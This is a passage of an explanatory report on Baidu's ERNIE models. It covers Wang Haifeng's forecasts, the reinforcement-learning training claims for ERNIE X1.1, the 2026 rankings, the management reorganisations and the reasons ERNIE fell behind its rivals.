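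The direction of the forecast was right. A preview of ERNIE 5.0 scored 85% on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American school mathematics competition, according to Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*. But Wang didn't say when the four abilities would amount to general AI or what level they would have to reach, so almost any improvement would fit his claim. The ratios he gave in Wuzhen also mean little without the tests behind them, because gains in "logic" and "understanding" have no common unit.

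### Agents and code

By 2024, Wang was talking more about agents, systems that plan a task, use software tools and check the results. He had described Baidu's first version in Wuzhen. At the Zhongguancun Forum on 27 April 2024, he explained how Baidu trained a "thinking model" for agents. Engineers first fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning, then taught it to prefer good decisions over bad ones, and finally used reinforcement learning to improve how it reflected on its results. The model could then work out how to use a tool by reading its manual.

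He also promised an assistant for professionals and a code agent that would let people without training write software, "making everyone a programmer", according to Baidu Tech Salon's *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng Discusses Latest Advances in Large Models* (2024).

This was a good forecast. Five months later, OpenAI released o1, which used reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other leading companies followed. Baidu (2025) reported that AI was generating 45% of its new code by September 2025. But Baidu is full of professional programmers, so this figure supports Wang's claim about the assistant more than his claim about everyone else.

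Baidu did not turn its early interest into a lead. The three highest-ranked models for code in early September 2026 all came from Anthropic, according to IT Home's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). That week, new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu entered the top 15 of the web development ranking, with Alibaba's in fourth place.

### AI as industrial production

Wang has argued since 2019 that deep learning is entering a stage of industrial mass production (工业大生产). In his view, it is like earlier industrial technologies in being standardised, because one framework and one type of model serve many purposes; automated, because software handles much of the work from training to deployment; and modular, because developers can assemble applications from ready-made parts.

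At Wave Summit in May 2021, Baidu said that a few pioneers in a company would first test a model, the company would form a team once the model proved useful, and eventually many people would build many applications at once (Zhang, 2021, *百度飞桨*). Wang emphasized making AI easier to use, so that developers no longer had to write algorithms from scratch.

In 2023, Wang compared the new large-model industry to chip manufacturing, in which a few foundries make chips for many designers. He said a few companies with enough data, computing power and expertise would produce the models, and everyone else would use them through simple platforms. His slogan was "集约化生产,平台化应用", roughly "concentrated production, platform-based use". By November of that year, Baidu and its partners had built more than ten models for particular industries, such as energy, finance and film.

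Much of this has happened. Most companies now adapt or rent a large model instead of training their own. But anyone can download a model whose developer publishes it, whereas a chip foundry keeps its customers partly because they cannot copy its factory. Baidu is also not the largest Chinese seller of large models. Yiou cites media reports from July 2026 that ByteDance's large-model business had reached $4 billion in annual recurring revenue, more than the other main Chinese model companies combined.

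### The ERNIE X1.1 announcement

Wang's most specific claims came at Wave Summit on 9 September 2025, when he introduced ERNIE X1.1, a model that reasons before it answers. Baidu built it on ERNIE 4.5 and trained it with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Deep News' *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng* (2025) connects each claimed gain with a different form of the method:

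| Ability | What the training rewards | Claimed gain over ERNIE X1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Answers that pass a check for consistency with known facts | 34.8% |
| Following instructions | Answers that pass an automatic check against the instructions | 12.5% |
| Acting as an agent | Successful sequences of reasoning and action over several rounds | 9.6% |

Instructions are the easiest of the three to check. If a user asks for a table of five cities with no text below it, a verifier can count the rows and look for extra text. Baidu gave few details of the consistency check, which is harder to design because it needs a reliable source of facts. For agents, the training links the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, with a chain of action, such as searches and tool calls. The model learns from whether the whole sequence worked as well as whether each thought looked sensible.

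Baidu also repeatedly trained the model on data the model had produced, according to GMT8press (2025). This provides new examples cheaply, but any mistake the checkers miss can end up in the next round's training data.

The three percentages compare ERNIE X1.1 with ERNIE X1, Baidu's previous reasoning model, and Baidu named no tests for them. It is also unclear whether they are relative gains or percentage points. If ERNIE X1 had answered half of a set of factual questions correctly, a relative gain of 34.8% would bring the new model to 67.4%, and a gain of 34.8 percentage points would bring it to 84.8%. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of ERNIE X1.1's reliability, and they don't show how it compares with other companies' models.

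Baidu said that ERNIE X1.1 beat DeepSeek's R1-0528 overall and matched GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claim about GPT-5 was probably too generous. The preview version of Baidu's next major model scored 29.1 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis in March 2026, according to Dataconomy. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, leading version 4.0 of the index with 51. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, but the gap is large.

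### Ma Yanjun and the move to open weights

Ma still managed Baidu's AI technology ecosystem in August 2023, when he announced version 2.5 of PaddlePaddle at Wave Summit. According to Baidu's account of the event (2023), he spoke about its new architecture, better tools for calculating derivatives and faster performance. One of the obstacles he had named in 2022 was the months a company needed to bring an AI application into use. Large models have since eased that obstacle, because a company can now test an idea with a rented model before training anything.

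Wang and Ma were promoting an open-source framework while Baidu kept its best models closed. Robin Li, rather than Wang or Ma, was the main public defender of closed models, which he expected to stay ahead of open ones. In July 2024 he played down the question, saying that no foundation model, open or closed, was worth anything without applications.

Baidu changed course after DeepSeek's open R1 model became a worldwide success in January 2025. It launched ERNIE 4.5 as a closed model that March, then on 30 June released the weights for ten variants with up to 424 billion parameters, according to TechTarget's *Baidu makes foundation model Ernie 4.5 open source*. Weights are the trained parameters that let others run and adapt a model. It is unclear what Wang and Ma thought of the decision. At Wave Summit that September, where Baidu released another open model, Wang's reported remarks were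 about ERNIE X1.1 and the number of developers.

The change was only partial. VentureBeat reported that Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 proprietary, and Baidu offered ERNIE 5.1 only through its own services. It released open weights for the much smaller ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base in November 2026. Baidu has used open weights to attract developers while keeping its largest recent models proprietary.

### Safety and human control

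Safety was a minor theme in Wang's speeches from 2023 to 2025. On CCTV-10 he said that fine-tuning and human feedback brought a model's output into line with human norms, habits and values. In Wuzhen he said that Baidu's agents could carry out tasks reliably and that their thinking was partly "white-box" (白盒化), meaning people could see some of the steps.

Visible steps help a user find mistakes, but the reasoning a model writes down may not match the computation that produced its answer. Wang also described agents that kept learning and improving on their own, but did not explain how people would check the changes. In these remarks, Wang treats safety mainly as a matter of product quality and takes no position on regulation or on how much independence an AI system should have. Ma's few known remarks do not cover either subject.

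### ERNIE in the rankings of 2026

| Date (2026) | Ranking | ERNIE's position |
|---|---|---|
| January | LMArena, text | ERNIE 5.0 eighth, first among Chinese models |
| May | Search Arena | ERNIE 5.1 fourth |
| June | QuestMobile, monthly users of AI apps in China | Outside the top ten |
| Early September | Arena (formerly LMArena), text | Below Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was twelfth |

LMArena scores models by showing people two anonymous answers to their question and asking which they prefer. The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0* (2026) reports that ERNIE 5.0 scored 1,460 in January, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and came second in the world in mathematics. This is the best independent support for Wang's claims of leadership. CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1* (2026) reports that when Baidu released ERNIE 5.1 in May, the company again claimed that its model rivaled the best foreign models in reasoning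 and agent tasks.

By early September, Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model, with 1,489 points, followed by models from Zhipu and Alibaba. The differences in quality were small. A model that is D points ahead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the votes. If ERNIE 5.0 had kept its January score, it would have been 29 points behind Kimi K3, and Kimi K3 would have won about 54% of the votes between them. The ranking also measures what people like, which may differ from what is correct.

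Baidu has lost more ground among users. Wang put ERNIE Bot's users at 70 million in November 2023. In June 2026, ERNIE was not among China's ten most popular AI apps, according to Yiou. The tenth had 6.2 million monthly users, and ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million. The count leaves out people who use ERNIE inside Baidu's search engine, but it shows how few choose it as a separate product. TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) reports that Baidu's management promised that return in August, an implicit admission that ERNIE had fallen behind.

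Wang seems to have said little in public about large models in 2026. The ERNIE 5.0 report, published that February, lists him first among its 438 authors. But when Baidu presented new models at its annual conference in November, *百度发布两款应用模型* (Zhao, 2026) quoted or named only two speakers, Robin Li and Jia Lei, who heads Baidu's applied model research.

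## Who has decided on Baidu's models since the reorganisations of 2025 and 2026?

Robin Li has controlled ERNIE directly since November 2025, when Baidu set up two model departments that report to him instead of to Wang Haifeng. A committee of young researchers has coordinated both departments since May 2026. Sun Tianxiang, who joined Baidu in July, runs the department that builds ERNIE's foundation models. Wang was still chief technology officer in late July 2026. His remaining posts give him a say in Baidu's technology in general, but he does not manage the teams that train ERNIE.

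### From Wang's groups to Li's departments

Wang led the development of ERNIE Bot while he was in charge of Baidu's AI and technology groups, which also included PaddlePaddle. Wu Tian became executive director of the AI group in 2018, responsible for PaddlePaddle, language processing and knowledge graphs, and became a vice president in 2020, according to 快科技's *入职20年 百度集团副总裁吴甜离职 97后接棒* (2026). The framework and language-model teams therefore appear to have had the same chain of managers, from Wu up to Wang and then Li.

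Baidu changed this on 25 November 2025. It put Wu in charge of a new foundation model research department (BMU), which was to build general-purpose models. Jia Lei, the chief architect of Baidu's speech technology, was given an applied model research department (AMU), which was to adapt models to particular businesses. Both departments reported to Li, the chief executive, according to Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025), which drew on Baidu's announcement. Wu kept working on foundation models but no longer reported to Li through Wang.

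In May 2026 Baidu added the Baidu Model Committee (BMC). CnTechPost's *Baidu steps up AI offensive with new model committee* (2026) says it covers everything from choosing technical approaches to training models and using them in products. If the AMU wanted chips to adapt a small model for customer service and the BMU wanted the same chips for a larger version of ERNIE, the BMC could weigh the two requests together. Without it, the two departments, being of equal rank, would have to take the dispute to Li. CnTechPost treats the BMU and AMU as parts of the committee, while Yiou places the committee above them and says it too reports to Li.

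Wu stopped leading the BMU in the same month and became deputy head of Baidu Research, under Wang. It is unconfirmed who ran the BMU until Sun arrived on 1 July. The department had already lost He Jingzhou, who had worked on large-model algorithms and moved to Baidu's search app after the app's development chief left in March.

On 29 October a Baidu public relations manager confirmed that Wu had left the company after about twenty years. The manager gave no reason, but said that Baidu's technical work was still progressing, according to National Business Daily's *吴甜已离职，百度基础模型进展持续推进* (2026).

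| Responsibility | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Wang's groups | Wu Tian, reporting to Li | Sun Tianxiang, reporting to Li |
| Models for particular businesses | Individual departments, at least for a time | Jia Lei, reporting to Li | Jia Lei, reporting to Li |
| Coordination of all large models | Wang, reporting to Li | Li | BMC, reporting to Li |

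### Researchers from outside Baidu

Baidu spent the first half of 2026 looking for someone who could reverse ERNIE's decline. Leiphone's *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人* (2026) reports that the company spoke to several people, including Lin Junyang, known for his work on Alibaba's Qwen models. Baidu chose Sun, who was born in 1997.

Sun had led the development of MOSS, an open-source chatbot similar to ChatGPT, during his doctorate at Fudan University in Shanghai. He had also published more than forty papers at major AI conferences and interned at Amazon's AI laboratory, according to Zhao Lei (2026), in *97年的孙天祥加入百度，任基础模型研发部负责人*. He then founded a start-up. MOSS gave him experience of a whole development cycle, from training to public testing, but it was a much smaller project than ERNIE 5.0. Sun joined the BMC when he took over the BMU.

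He soon brought in other people. On 3 September, 申妈的朋友圈's *百度BMU引入北美神秘大神，原DeepSeek研究员出任文心多模态负责人* (2026) reported two appointments:

- A researcher with the pseudonym Wu Qin (武钦) would help strengthen ERNIE's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general data. Sun told staff that Wu Qin had spent two years developing large models at a leading North American laboratory. Wu Qin's real name is not public, so outsiders cannot check this.
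- Wei Haoran became head of algorithms for ERNIE's multimodal work, which covers images and other data besides text. Wei had worked on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models and led its DeepSeek-OCR series, which reads text in images. He joined Baidu in early 2026 and moved to the BMU with his team.

By September, Baidu had replaced Wu Tian, who had spent most of her career at the company, with an outsider. It had also given two more recruits responsibility for core parts of its ERNIE model.

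### What authority does Wang still have?

Baidu said in November 2025 that Wang would keep three posts. The dates of the latest confirmations differ:

| Post | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|
| Chief technology officer | Late July 2026 |
| Chair of the Technical Strategy Committee (TSC) | Late July 2026 |
| Head of Baidu Research | November 2025; Yiou repeated it in August 2026 |
| Director of the national laboratory | Baidu's undated biography |
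| Member of the BMC | Unconfirmed |

Wang is probably not on the BMC, because Baidu describes its members as young researchers and he was already working at Toshiba in 2002. But Sun is the only confirmed member, and as chief technology officer, Wang could attend meetings without being a member.

The TSC is his clearest remaining source of influence. It plans the company's technical direction, sets engineering standards, encourages departments to share technology and trains young engineers, according to ITBear's *百度TSC换届注入90后新力量，强化AI人才布局并完善内部培养体系*. Several specialists born in the 1990s, including Sun, joined in late July 2026. Wang remained chair, and Chen Yang, a vice president, became secretary-general.

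Wang therefore chairs a committee that includes the head of the BMU. Wang could use the committee to press for common tools or coding standards that affect ERNIE. But the BMC is more specifically responsible for models, and Sun's department reports to Li, so Wang would probably need Li's support to overrule Sun on how to train ERNIE.

The PaddlePaddle team's current place in Baidu is unconfirmed. It was last clearly in the AI group under Wu Tian, whose duties from 2020 included the platform. Some of the team may have followed her to the BMU, because ERNIE's training depends on their work, or they may have stayed with Wang. The cloud group is a third possibility. Liu (2026) reports in *不怪Robin不努力* that the group's infrastructure division took over Qianfan, Baidu's platform for using and adapting models, in August 2026, but does not list PaddlePaddle among the transfers. Ma Yanjun's current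 post is also unconfirmed; he still managed Baidu's AI technology ecosystem in August 2023.

### Baidu's explanation

Baidu presented the November 2025 change as a way to focus. The BMU and AMU would work on separate problems towards a common goal, and model development would have the chief executive's direct attention. This fits an internal speech from that July in which, according to Liu, Li told staff that Baidu could not win every game and should choose fewer directions.

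In November Baidu praised Wu and Jia as leaders who had risen within the company and as part of a move towards younger management. By July 2026 its emphasis had shifted to new recruits. *百度持续加码AI技术投入：再次引入年轻技术人才* (2026), a piece of company publicity in Caijing, argued that organisational change was already producing better products. It cited Unlimited OCR, an open model for reading documents that gained more than 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub within five days.

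That example supports the decision to hire Wei, whose team built Unlimited OCR. But it is weak evidence for the new structure, because Baidu released the model on 22 June, before Sun arrived and before Wei's team moved to the BMU.

Baidu was also cutting costs. Three days after the November announcement, TrendForce's *Baidu Reportedly Launches Its Biggest Layoffs in Years* (2025) cited a *South China Morning Post* report that the company was dismissing staff and reshaping parts of its AI organisation after a loss-making quarter. Yiou puts the workforce at 35,900 at the end of 2025, down from 41,300 in 2022. Baidu may therefore have sought focus partly to save money.

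### The commercial criticism

Yiou argues, more harshly, that Li took control of the models because Wang was a capable technologist but less successful at turning research into revenue. Baidu spent more than 100 billion yuan on research and development in ten years, but its annual revenue rose only from 124.5 billion yuan in 2021 to 129.1 billion in 2025. Its market value fell from a peak of about $120 billion in 2021 to $35 billion.

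Yiou infers this from the sequence of events and from an unnamed person close to Baidu, who said that the company had paid too much attention to technology and needed to bring it to market faster. It quotes no statement by Li to this effect. In public, Li sounded more patient than Yiou's account suggests, though he may have been less so in private. At Baidu's annual conference in November 2026, he and Lenovo's chief executive, Yang Yuanqing, agreed that it was too early to judge AI by its return on investment, according to Yicai's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑* (2026).

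The criticism also holds Wang responsible for sales he did not control. Li had handed the AI cloud business to Shen Dou in May 2022, before ERNIE Bot existed. Wang can reasonably take some of the blame if the model was too weak to sell, but the cloud group was responsible for finding customers.

Baidu's reply is that AI already brings in a great deal of money. Baidu (2026) described AI-powered business as "firmly established as the core of Baidu" when it published its results for the second quarter. The annual figures, from Baidu's results for 2025, show where the growth came from:

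| AI-powered business, billion yuan | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 14.8 | 19.8 | 34% |
| Applications | 9.8 | 10.2 | 5% |
| AI-native marketing | 2.4 | 9.8 | 301% |
| Total, as reported | 27.0 | 40.0 | 48% |

Marketing accounts for 7.4 billion of the 13 billion yuan increase, or about 57%. Advertisers might otherwise have spent some of that money on Baidu's older kinds of advertisement. Cloud infrastructure added 5 billion, but customers who rent Baidu's chips can run another company's model on them. Applications added only 0.4 billion.

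The pattern continued in the second quarter of 2026. Liu reports that AI revenue rose 25% from a year earlier and cloud infrastructure revenue 50%, while applications grew 3% and online marketing as a whole shrank 19%. Baidu can fairly say that its AI business is growing, but these figures don't show that ERNIE is a commercial success.

### Why did ERNIE fall behind?

On the August 2026 call about second-quarter results, Li said he was confident of returning ERNIE to the first tier of foundation models. ERNIE was still far behind its rivals among consumers. In September, ByteDance's Doubao had more than 400 million monthly users and Alibaba's Qwen app had 158 million, according to figures Liu cites from the research firm QuestMobile. ERNIE's assistant did not appear in the ranking. Baidu's only app in the top ten was DuMate, an office-work agent from Shen's cloud group, which came tenth with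 8.49 million.

Leiphone attributes part of the slowdown to data, and one insider said that data problems had become an important reason why ERNIE improved slowly. People inside Baidu had seen the text from its search engine and its publishing platform, Baijiahao, as an advantage in training, but Leiphone adds that this old material may have become a burden as the company tried to reach a higher standard.

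The claim is plausible. A search engine has to index repetitive and badly written pages because someone may look for them, but a model trained on too many of them learns less from each token. Difficult code and carefully checked mathematical solutions are more useful for teaching a model to reason, and a search index does not supply them in clean form. But the claim rests on anonymous testimony, and outsiders would need to know what ERNIE's training data contained to test it.

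Leiphone also contrasts Baidu's earlier AI leaders, who came to large models from search, language processing and knowledge graphs, with Sun's generation, who learned the field through open models, agents and rapid releases. Experience with the newer methods should help, but age is only a rough guide to who has it. Wang, for example, was early to describe agents trained with reinforcement learning.

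Li's priorities may also have contributed. In December 2023 he urged Baidu and the industry to compete on applications, and he repeated the point in 2024. If Baidu's managers followed that advice, they had less reason to put people and chips into a stronger foundation model. Liu takes Li's side and suggests that Li's subordinates may have lacked the ability to carry out his plans, but gives no example of Wang or Wu failing to do so.

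In November 2026 Li described duplicated work as another problem. When large models first appeared, Baidu's engineers were keen to fine-tune open-source models for their own products. The results were good at first, but new versions of the underlying models soon overtook them, according to Yicai's *李彦宏：AI变革时代百度踩过这些坑* (2026).

For example, a team might spend two months teaching a model to answer questions about insurance. If the next general model answers them better without special training, the team has to start again or abandon its version. When ten departments do this separately, they also prepare data and run tests ten times over. Li said Baidu at first let departments train their own models and later gave the work to a dedicated team, which was more efficient and stopped resources from being spread too thinly.

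He apparently did not name the team or say when the change happened. The team was most likely the AMU, because its task is to adapt models for Baidu's businesses. The open-source models probably came from other companies, since Baidu did not release the weights of ERNIE 4.5 until June 2025. If so, some of Baidu's engineers were building products on rival models while Wang was still in charge of ERNIE.
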